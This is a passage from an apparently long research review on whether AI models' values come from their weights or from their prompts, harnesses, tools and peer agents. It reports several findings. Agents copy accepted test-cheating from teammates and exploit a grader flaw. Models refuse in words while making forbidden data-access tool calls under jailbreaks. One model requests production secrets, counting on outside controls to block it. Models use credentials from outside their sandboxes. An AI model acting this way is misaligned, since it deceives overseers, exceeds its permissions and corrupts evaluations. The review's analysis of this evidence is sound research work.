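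The correlation of 0.96 favours the view that the models' priorities are largely stable. It is a Spearman rank correlation, which for n outcomes is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an outcome moves. If each of 50 outcomes moved four places, Σd² would be 800 and ρ would be 1 − 4,800/124,950, or about 0.96. So the figure is compatible with a good deal of local reshuffling, but hardly any outcome can have moved from one end of the ranking to the other. A model that puts nuclear war near the bottom when it writes a news article will put it there in a vlog too.

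Part of this agreement comes from the choice of outcomes. Almost any two sensible rankings of a list that contains both nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease will be highly correlated. Within the 14 outcomes about human life in different regions, the correlation between tasks averaged 0.88, but it fell to 0.42 for Qwen's worst pair of tasks. Each of these outcomes concerns one death or one year of healthy life, so they may be nearly tied, and a slight change in preference could reorder them. The correlations for self-preservation are even harder to interpret because that category contains only four outcomes, so swapping two adjacent outcomes lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

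Whether the rankings count as stable therefore depends on what an evaluator wants to conclude. The evidence supports the claim that these models rank preventing a nuclear war above receiving money, whatever they are writing, but not claims about whose life a model values slightly more.

An exploratory experiment also compared the influence of models and tasks on ordinary writing. Nine models wrote on 100 topics in the same five formats, and two classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits. On average, differences between models and differences between tasks each accounted for 40% of the variation in scores, and the interaction between the two accounted for the remaining 20%. But the typical score differed by only 0.3 percentage points from that of a reference text on the same topic, so a large share of the variation does not imply a large change in behaviour.

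### Problems with the exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues define the exchange rate between outcomes A and B as the ratio of their utilities, |μ(A)/μ(B)|. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate among the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure depends on the choice of zero point for the utility scale, so it doesn't necessarily mean that values changed a lot between tasks.

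Choices between outcomes reveal only differences in utility, so a researcher has to decide which outcome counts as zero. Trhlik and colleagues chose "no change from the current state". Suppose that in a news article A has a utility of 2 and B a utility of 0.2, so the rate is 10. If the current state has 0.2 less utility on Reddit, A and B rise to 2.2 and 0.4 relative to it, and the rate falls to 5.5. The difference between A and B is still 1.8, so with unchanged variances the model chooses A over B as often as before.

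Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavoured the status quo on Reddit. A utility near zero makes the problem worse, because dividing by it gives a huge ratio, and a small error in the utility changes that ratio enormously. For one in twenty pairs of outcomes, Mistral's rates varied by a factor of more than 155. Measuring against $1 million or $100 million probably reduces this problem. The value of a human life in money then varied by a factor of 1.89 in the median case, though this figure also depends on where zero lies.

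It is also unclear how much of the variation is noise. Trhlik and colleagues tested how rewording and temperature affected country rankings, but not exchange rates. Even a model with fixed utilities would show some gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates. When Qwen answered without reasoning first, its median variation fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. Much of Qwen's variation therefore arose in the reasoning it wrote before choosing.

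The exchange rates in the original study do not depend on zero. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good X and fitted the curve

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b

with its own a and b for each good. The exchange rate follows from the quantities at which two goods have equal utility, and adding the same number to every utility leaves those quantities unchanged. But such rates can be fragile for another reason. If goods X and Y have the same a, one unit of X is worth exp((b(X) − b(Y))/a) units of Y. With an invented a of 0.2, a difference of 0.46 between the two values of b gives a rate of about 10 to 1, and a difference of 0.32 gives about 5 to 1. A modest change in utility halves the rate. Trhlik and colleagues asked about only one quantity of each kind of animal and each kind of benefit to human life, so their experiment doesn't show how far the ten-to-one trade between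 American and Japanese lives would move.

### A changed preference or a changed guess

When a model writes a first-person vlog script, the user is the one who will read it aloud. If the script says that Brazil has better vibes than Switzerland, the model may be predicting what such a person would say. A speechwriter who works for two rival candidates likewise praises different policies for each without changing her own views. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user expects.

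An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose an evaluator tells the model that its choice will decide which of two charities receives a donation and will not appear in the text. The differences between tasks should shrink if the model had been guessing what the text should say, but remain if the task had changed its preferences. The donation would need to be credible, since the model might otherwise treat the charities as part of the fiction.

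The distinction hardly matters to someone reading a news article, since the article favours one country either way. But it matters to an evaluator who wants to predict what the same model will do as an agent with a budget to spend, because a guess about a genre may have no influence there. Such a guess would also be consistent with a stable priority behind the changing choices, which is to write what the user wants. An agent that ranks obedience first will similarly act differently under different instructions.

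### Adaptation and drift

Even a real change in behaviour may not be a defect. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) uses the term "calibrated contextual adaptation" for behaviour that changes when the relevant norm changes and stays constant when it does not. In appropriate adaptation, an agent acts differently because the value requires something different in the new situation, as when a coding agent gives an engineer the full error log and a customer a short, accurate summary. In unprincipled drift, an agent acts differently although the value requires the same thing as before, as when it admits failures only to polite users. An agent can also fail by not changing its behaviour, for example by sending the customer 40 pages of logs.

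Many of the shifts between writing tasks are hard to classify, because no norm settles whether a vlogger should find Japan cooler than Nigeria. Shifts on factual questions are easier to classify, because a country's life expectancy is the same in an essay as in a vlog. Claude's choices about life expectancy still differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of tasks. The drift seems to have been narrow, however, because when Trhlik and colleagues pooled the tasks, Claude's answers consistently favoured one country in every pair of countries except Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are similar. The shift in how Claude ranked deaths against AI self-modification is more troubling, because writing a school essay is no reason to care less about a death, although a model may treat an essay as an exercise in arguing for a thesis.

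Professional rules provide clearer norms. A doctor may sometimes withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer's duty of honesty is first to the court, even when this harms the client. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi collected 24 professional and regulatory documents on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. They used these to write 107 scenarios and gave each one to 12 models ten times. Three language models judged whether each recommended action matched the professional rule.

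The average score was 95.9%, with partial credit for hedged answers, so models can evidently recommend the right action in many professional settings. But this is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because 80 of the scenarios tested the default rule, only 24 tested a recognised exception, and three were borderline. A model could therefore score well by applying a general principle everywhere. Consistent with this, models gave a general principle as their reason, instead of the correct professional framework, in 42.1% of answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the correct framework most often, in 76.9% of its answers, and Gemma 2 27B least often, in 25.6%.

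A model can act on a rule without naming it, just as a doctor can keep a patient's information private without citing the code of practice, so the justifications are poor evidence of how a model reached its answer. The measurement is also uncertain, because one judge found the correct framework in 28.9% of all answers and the other two found it in about 50%, though all three ranked the models similarly.

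A second experiment tested directly for drift by changing a feature of the scenario while keeping the professional rule the same. Naming the profession made a difference of only 1.0 percentage points, and casting the model as adviser rather than decision-maker made a difference of 0.9. Raising the stakes had a larger effect. Models acted appropriately 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low, even though Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote both versions to fall on the same side of any threshold in the rules.

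Some individual changes were much larger than the average. In medical scenarios about honesty, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the omitted information had serious consequences and 8.8% when it had minor ones. In medical scenarios about confidentiality, the effect was usually reversed. Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30.0% at high stakes, and nine other models also scored lower at high stakes. Both results could arise because models disclose information more readily when the stakes are higher, which raises their scores where the rule requires disclosure and lowers them where it requires secrecy.

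A tendency to speak up more when a matter is serious is a simple if-then profile, and many people would think it reasonable. It counts as drift only under the professional rules, which require candour about small errors and confidentiality below a set threshold of harm. Any charge of drift depends on a standard like this, which can be wrong. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi relied mainly on British, American and international documents, and no practitioner checked their scenarios. One of their largest effects, on secrecy in national security, disappeared when they used the labels of only one of the three judges.

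### Stories that should make no difference

Shaw and colleagues tested for drift more directly by adding stories and images that should not matter under any reasonable norm. They chose 30 short texts and 30 images, each set split equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties. In one test, the story came first, then the word "Later", then a moral choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The models were GPT-4.1 and three much smaller ones with three to four billion weights each.

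In dilemmas where both actions broke some moral rule, the stories shifted the probability of an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's most likely choice may often have stayed the same despite these shifts. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories usually made the right action less likely. The largest drop was about 30 points, for a small Llama model. But unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones, so much of the larger drop seems to come from adding any story at all.

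Mood had a clearer effect when models judged other people's conduct. After an unpleasant story, Gemma 3 4B was 48 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one. When the dilemmas were long posts from a Reddit forum, the stories still changed the verdicts, but in no consistent direction. Images had weaker effects than text.

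Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that preferences stayed stable when they placed software extracts before their questions. The extracts had no emotional content and no connection with the person in the question, while the stories were about "you", the person who then faced the moral choice. The models also differed. The software test used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while in the story tests GPT-4.1 consistently showed smaller effects than the small models. Evaluators testing whether irrelevant text affects a model should therefore try several kinds.

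Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect for two of the small models. In a limited test on Qwen3 4B, reasoning before answering did not help much either. That model's reasoning suggests why. After a story about an untidy roommate, it wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and considered how this would affect what the user would do. It used the story to predict a person's behaviour, although the question was which action to choose. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as morally irrelevant is open to dispute. A bad mood is a poor reason to leave an injured person in the road, but it is relevant to predicting whether someone will. If a model predicts what a person would do when asked which action to choose, its answers will vary with the story even if the weights also contain a stable view of what is right.

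## How agents' conduct changes with their software, tools and peers

Most of the experiments so far recorded what a model wrote when someone asked it to choose. An agent seldom gets such a question. It has a job, tools and a stream of files and messages, and it sees the result of each step before it takes the next. It may get no signal when finishing the job starts to conflict with honesty or somebody's privacy.

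Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers to questionnaires are poor evidence of how it will act. They criticise tests that give a model a short description of a situation, usually with ready-made options, and treat its answer as a sign of how it will behave in use. These tests include the paired choices used by Mazeika and colleagues. Inferring behaviour from such answers assumes that they carry over to what the model does inside a harness, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalization, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. They concentrate on scaffold-generalization because they think other critics have neglected it.

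Their main example is a model that could copy itself. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it works inside an AI company, that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive a chat about lunch, a cheerful email about a model upgrade, the fire safety policy and a list of files. It would have to work out that the upgrade affected it, think of copying itself, and do so through a series of commands that each look harmless. The two cases differ in what the model reads, what it can do, how long the exchange lasts and how the harness organises its reasoning. The questionnaire answer predicts what the agent would do only if none of these four differences changes the model's choice.

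Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about competence. In one study, a simple harness raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This hardly bears on values, since a better planner may still have the same aims. Studies of harmful requests are more relevant, because models that refused such requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open.

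They also point out that if a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is a false prediction of what it would do. Averaging over many wordings could make the results more reliable, as Epstein argued about people, but only by removing the noise that wording adds. If models systematically answer one way and act another, the average will still be wrong, however many questions an evaluator asks.

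### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Arnold Cartagena and Ariane Teixeira compared what AI models said with what they did in the same run, in a different *Mind the Gap* from the paper about forced choices. They gave six models simulated tools for work in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, hiring, law and computer operations. In seven scenarios for each field, a user asked for something that required forbidden access to sensitive data. Five of the seven used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to persuade a model to break its rules. The system prompt either had nothing added or ended with an instruction to check authorisation and protect privacy, or with one to call tools proactively. There were 17,420 usable runs, including controls with legitimate requests. A program checked whether the model had attempted any forbidden call.

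| Share of runs with no forbidden call | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The "gap" of the title is a run in which the final reply refuses and shows no personal data, although the model has made a forbidden tool call. In one such run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to query clinical data and export a document. Five of the six models did this in less than 10% of runs under every prompt. GPT-5.2 did it in 21% of runs under the neutral prompt and 28% under the tool-encouraging one, where 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. Even under the safety prompt, the six models produced 219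 such runs, about 5% of the total, all of which an evaluator who read only the replies would have counted as safe.

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that safety training has worked mainly on text and only partly on the choice of tools. If so, the weights contain one tendency for words and another for actions, and the two can conflict. Some of the cases may have a simpler explanation. Because the tool calls come before the final reply, a model may have opened the records, recognised the problem and then declined to pass them on. With real patient records the query would still be a breach, but the model would have changed its mind rather than contradicted itself.

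Claude's lead is also hard to interpret. Under the neutral prompt, it used no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models did badly, with only 11% to 24% of those runs free of forbidden calls. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is no better than the other models at judging requests. This may be unfair to Claude, because not using tools is a sensible response to most of these requests, and their calculation excludes the runs in which a model did that. A better test would measure how often Claude uses its tools when the request is legitimate.

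They also describe Claude's safety as largely intrinsic to its training, since the prompt changed its rate of forbidden behaviour by only 21 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 57. But Claude had little room to improve. Its rate fell from 26% with the tool-encouraging prompt to 5% with the safety prompt, while Grok's fell from 76% to 43%, so Claude's response was proportionally stronger than Grok's. Whether two models differ in sensitivity can therefore depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or proportionally, unless the same change moves them in opposite directions. The instruction to use tools proactively led five models to make forbidden calls in more runs and DeepSeek to make them in fewer. DeepSeek's average number of tool calls also fell, from 3.4 to 1.8, and nobody has explained why.

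In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced the share of replies that exposed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the software, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

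In one run, Claude relied on this kind of protection. It recognised a jailbreak and wrote that it would not play along. It then requested four production secrets, including a database password, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. Those controls blocked the requests, but in a product without them, the same reasoning would have exposed the secrets.

### One model in several harnesses

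Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested agents' values on a larger scale. They built 394 simulated environments, such as software for a particular kind of office, and wrote 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict without the instructions mentioning it. The values come from 28 psychological inventories with 332 dimensions in total. For each task, a judge model reads the record of what the agent did and gives a score y of 0, 1 or 2 on several items for each value, and each item has a weight w. The agent's adherence to the value is

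10 × Σwy / (2Σw)

so full marks on every item give 10, and full marks on half of several equally weighted items, with nothing on the rest, give 5. When three psychologists scored 100 runs by the same rules, they agreed with the judge about which value the agent had favoured, or that it favoured neither, in 92 of them.

The paper opens with a theorem about when an agent's values are identical to those of the model inside it. Let ν be the probability distribution of the evidence about values that an observer collects, either from the model's text or from the agent's actions. The value profile V is the list of average scores that ν gives under every possible bounded scoring rule. According to the theorem,

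V(text) = V(agent) if and only if ν(text) = ν(agent).

The proof of the less obvious direction uses a scoring rule that gives 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise. The rule's average is the probability of that event, so equal profiles imply equal probabilities for every event. Because the profile contains everything that anyone could calculate from the evidence, it is almost true by definition that two profiles match only when the evidence does. As Dong and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not establish that agents and models must differ. Also, any difference in the recorded evidence makes the profiles differ, even one that nobody would call a difference in values.

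The experiments ran 14 models in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Three of the models were then moved into other harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw. Codex raised one model's score and lowered another's on closed-mindedness, which is part of a questionnaire about the need for definite answers.

| Closed-mindedness | ReAct | Codex | Change |
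|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.96 | 3.29 | −2.67 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.18 | 7.67 | +3.49 |

Codex changed the two models' scores by amounts that differ by 6.16 points. This difference is the size of the interaction between model and harness, and it would be zero if their effects simply added up. An evaluator who averaged the two changes would report that Codex raises closed-mindedness by 0.41 points, even though Kimi's score rose by much more than that and GPT-5.4's fell. The evaluator also couldn't say which model is more closed-minded, because GPT-5.4 scores higher in ReAct and Kimi scores higher in Codex. Changing the scale could not remove this reversal.

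A reversal could also be noise. Dong and colleagues report that scores vary between repeated runs with an average standard deviation of 0.31 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.44 (0.31 × √2). The changes in the table are far larger. Another reversal is less certain. OpenClaw lowered GPT-5.4's preference for predictability from 8.13 to 7.36 and raised Kimi's from 7.36 to 8.13, and each change is less than two standard deviations. Identical scores like these also suggest that some results are based on few tasks, which would make them vary more than average. Across all the repeated runs, harness effects kept their direction 87% of the time.

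Dong and colleagues conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing to a different family of models. They note that a model's score on a value differed by more than 1 point between harnesses in 74% of cases, while the models' spread in ReAct was only 0.33 to 1.25 points, depending on the inventory. The comparison is uneven because the harness figure is based on single values, while the model figures compare averages over all the values in an inventory, where high and low scores cancel out. On respect for authority, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash 2.09, a difference of 5.7 points and more than any harness effect in the study. Averaged over the five moral values in that inventory, no two of the 14 models were more than 0.33 points apart.

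A fairer comparison takes one value at a time and compares the differences among three models with the differences among three harnesses. For the 31 values tested in several harnesses, the three models' published scores were on average 1.2 points apart in ReAct and 1.5 points apart in OpenClaw. Across three harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores had an average range of 1.3 points, and GPT-5.4's had an average range of 1.6. Noise alone would produce a range of about 0.5. The conclusion therefore roughly holds for these three models, but it may not hold for a wider selection. Because only Kimi ran in all four harnesses, nobody can neatly divide the total variation between models, harnesses and their interaction.

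Some priorities hardly changed. Collectivism ranked first or second among the ten values measured in every pairing of model and harness, and indulgence never scored above 4.6. A harness can change which of two models scores higher on one value while leaving other values unchanged.

Dong and colleagues also tried to impose a ranking of five moral values on each model, using either a prompt in ReAct or a skill, which is a file of instructions that a fuller harness loads for the model. Skills put an average of 3.7 values in exactly the intended place, compared with 1.3 for prompts. A random order would put one in place on average, so the prompts achieved little by this measure. The figure for skills uses only the best harness for each model, which makes skills look more effective. Still, GPT-5.4 in Codex adopted the entire intended ranking, which was very different from its own.

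### A prompt that transformed one model and not another

The same change to a system prompt can have quite different effects on different models. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who also imagined two medical products with identical weights, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each of four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain, and the others told the model to ask clarifying questions, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. Two raters who did not know which prompt the model had received scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check the answer. When they disagreed, the lower score counted.

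On the 12 questions that left out important details, the checking prompt raised Claude's average score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four prompts. Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, at 1.25, and only 0.50 with the prompt meant to help, but the differences between its scores were not statistically significant. The effect of S in the formula B = f(M, S, C) therefore depends on M, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt that makes one model's answers easy to check will do the same for another.

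The result for GPT-4o calls for some caution. The paper illustrates the checking prompt with a GPT-4o conversation from outside the experiment, about taking potassium with a blood pressure drug. In that conversation, the model states its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify the advice, and gets the full score of 2. So GPT-4o can respond to such a prompt at least sometimes, and 12 short transcripts per prompt may be too few to show how often. The four "scaffolds" were only system prompts, without tools or memory, so the experiment covers a small part of what a harness can change.

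Standard benchmarks would not have detected the change in Claude. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders examine 16 benchmarks for eight features of interaction. None measured whether a reply helps the user check it, and only one even partly measured whether the user can steer how the model works. The coders agreed closely, but the researchers chose the features themselves, and several of the benchmarks were not designed to measure interaction. The audit supports only the conclusion that a high score on these benchmarks does not establish how a product will behave in these respects.

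### Other agents as part of the environment

An agent's environment increasingly includes other agents. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team thinks agents could plausibly come to interact with each other more than people interact with people or agents. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. After they correctly solved 37, one agent discovered a flaw in the automatic grader and recorded it in a shared library. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but joined in under competitive pressure.

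An observation like this can't show that the agents corrupted one another. The remaining problems were probably the hardest, so the agents may have been ready to cheat by then and lacked only a method. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a similar difficulty about agents that shared exploits on a message board, since they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

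*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on the programming problems of Zhong and colleagues, in which one test expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team conditions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. Each submission was usually labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

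Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, before seeing anyone else cheat, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the high first-round rate to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone but received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not receive it.

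Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate who cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

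Seeing an accepted cheat influenced agents mainly within the same conversation. When these agents then got a new problem with an empty record, they cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. Fresh agents that took over with only their predecessor's notes cheated in 39% of cases.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. The share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of influence than the experiments with planted records, because the planted agent was the only cheating neighbour Vaid assigned. On a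 second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread also depended on the task.

### Is copying peers a disposition in the weights?

These models had fixed weights, and the rule against cheating was the same in every condition. Yet a model that would have looked fairly honest when tested alone would not have looked so in a team. Vaid concludes that tests of single agents miss a social form of misalignment. This seems to favour the view that honesty is a property of the model and its environment together.

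But the way a model responds to its teammates also depends on its weights. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, as did 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of gpt-5.6-terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had evidently noticed the problem and wasn't just failing to exploit it. The teammates' code was part of the environment, but the differences between models facing the same kind of record came from their weights. Each model therefore has an if-then profile, which could include "cheats once a cheat has been accepted".

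It is less clear that the condition in this profile is about peers. An agent might be following what the group tolerates, seeking whatever the system accepts, or reusing code that works. The 30 agents that cheated alone, after reading only how acceptance works, had no peers to follow. When Vaid presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. The teammate made some difference, but most of the effect occurred without one. When the record had neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 still copied the cheat, which suggests that working code alone is a strong temptation.

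These explanations are hard to separate because an honest solution always failed the faulty test and so was never labelled "accepted". Every record therefore paired approval with cheating, just as records paired approval with honesty in the setting where the user wanted to hear about failures. A further experiment could reverse the labels, marking an honest report of the faulty test as accepted and the cheat as rejected. An agent that seeks acceptance should then report the fault, while one that reuses working code should still cheat. Another experiment could test whether agents simply copy their teammates by giving all the teammates a harmless habit, such as an odd way of naming variables, that brings no reward and doesn't help solve the task.

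Claude's refusal to copy may not extend to other settings either. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two Claude versions have different weights and the two studies used different tasks, so only a test of both versions on both sets of tasks could show whether the weights or the tasks made the difference.

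## What the weights contribute

An evaluator can measure what the weights contribute by keeping the environment fixed and swapping one model for another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic compared two models this way in sandboxes, which are environments meant to keep an agent from accessing anything outside them. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

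If both models had the same scenarios and the same harness, the difference of 36 percentage points comes from the weights. Some of it may arise because Mythos 5.2 is better at recognizing tests, since cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it scored higher on this than several earlier models. Models also differed in Vaid's experiments, where Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheats that the other models usually copied.

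Results like these make the best case for locating values in the model. They show that models can behave very differently in the same environment, and that a developer can greatly change an agent's conduct by changing its weights. They are weaker evidence that the conduct is stable across environments. If one key opens Shoemaker's door and another doesn't, the difference is in the keys, but a different lock might reverse the result. An evaluator has to compare the models in several environments to find out whether the better one stays better.

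Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5. In long conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. On single requests, it gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic calls the two models broadly comparable, so some of these differences may be noise. If they are real, the new weights changed the model's if-then profile (how it behaves in each kind of situation) without making it more or less harmless in general.

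Other results in the same comparison suggest a broader tendency. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, and it refused malicious requests least often. A single change in the weights that made the model more willing to help with security work could explain both the good result and the bad one.

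Some traits are defined partly by the environment. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This difference is in the models' weights, but it might not show in a product whose system prompt has no such instructions.

### 106 models among human survey answers

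Zhang and colleagues, who compared 106 models with respondents to the World Values Survey, make a more general case for stable values in the weights. They used 242 survey questions about religion, politics, the economy and social life. For each of ten values, a model's score is

Σ w(q) × Σ P(a | q) φ(a)

where the first sum runs over the questions q and the second over the possible answers a. P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and φ(a) is the number assigned to that answer. The weight w(q) is 1 if the question counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is irrelevant. Each model therefore gets a profile of ten numbers, as does each person.

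On a map of these profiles, the models cluster fairly tightly at the edge of the region that people occupy. Many are unusually far from the human average. GPT-4o is 0.952 away and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 away, while people are 0.527 away on average. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and attribute it to training, which compresses many human perspectives into one positive and consistent outlook. They sorted the human respondents into five types and found that most leading models came closest to the rarest, which makes up about 10.5% of people and scores high on novelty, power and independence.

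The group is less uniform than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues list individual profiles for 12 closed models. Nine of these are closest to that type, but six of the nine come from OpenAI. Only one of the ten open models they list is closest to it. The answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also varied at least twice as much as those of any other model on the list.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that about half of the models in the list varied less than the population of any country. But this compares variation between people with variation between repeated answers from the same weights. One person who took the survey many times would probably also vary less than a country.

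### Prompts, reasoning and training

The survey questions came with descriptions of situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy significantly affected six. Power, hedonism and stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement) changed most. Universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) hardly changed.

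Reasoning before answering had a small direct effect. The largest average shift was 0.056, for hedonism. Reasoning also made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic pressure, norms and hierarchy, but 13% more responsive to risk.

Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage in which a developer trains a model to follow instructions. Tuning made answers more uniform and shifted the whole profile, but the direction of the shift depended on the developer. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human reference profile, while early Llama models moved in a quite different direction. These comparisons isolate the effect of tuning better than comparisons between unrelated models, because each pair has the same pre-training.

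A formula that combines weights, situation and reasoning accounted for an average of 60% of the variation in scores (a mean R² of 0.60), but this figure doesn't show how much is due to the weights alone. Zhang and colleagues found that adding reasoning never worsened the fit, and they take this as evidence that its effects are systematic. But adding a factor normally can't worsen a formula's fit to the data it was estimated from, so their claim needs a test on new data.

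They also asked which values a developer could change with a prompt and which needed more training. For ten values in each of two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they predicted which method would work with the least training, then checked the predictions on a second dataset.

| Cheapest method predicted to work | Cases | Confirmed on the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 12 |
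| Reasoning before answering | 2 | 0 |
| Further training | 5 | 1 |
| New pre-training | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five values that supposedly needed further training changed with a prompt alone. One was power in Qwen; in a separate test, a prompt raised its score from 0.44 to 0.85. Only tradition resisted prompts in both models on both datasets. The experiment did not include any pre-training, so the prediction that changing tradition in Qwen would require new pre-training is based on the failure of less intensive methods.

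These two models' stated values are mostly easy to change, and the case for a rigid core rests largely on one value. The weights may still contain values, because a model could store a priority that any firm instruction overrides. An employee with strong opinions may similarly stick to the company's position at work.

### What survey answers can show about conduct

People's answers to values surveys are informative because they are connected to how people live. Someone who says wealth matters a great deal can choose a job for its salary. A language model has no salary, family or religion, so it is unclear what its answer to the same question would lead it to do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the scales were designed for people and may miss features that only models have.

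The prompts each describe a person's circumstances, which raises the same doubt as the writing tasks did. A model given a description of a strict hierarchy may be predicting what a person in it would answer, and the constant part of the model's profile might reflect only its prediction of how a typical respondent would answer.

Researchers could test whether the survey profiles relate to how models act by comparing them with what agents do. For example, they could check whether models with high scores for power also request more permissions than their tasks require. Without such a comparison, the survey supports only the narrower conclusion that training leaves models with recognisable patterns of answers.

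### Many characters in one set of weights

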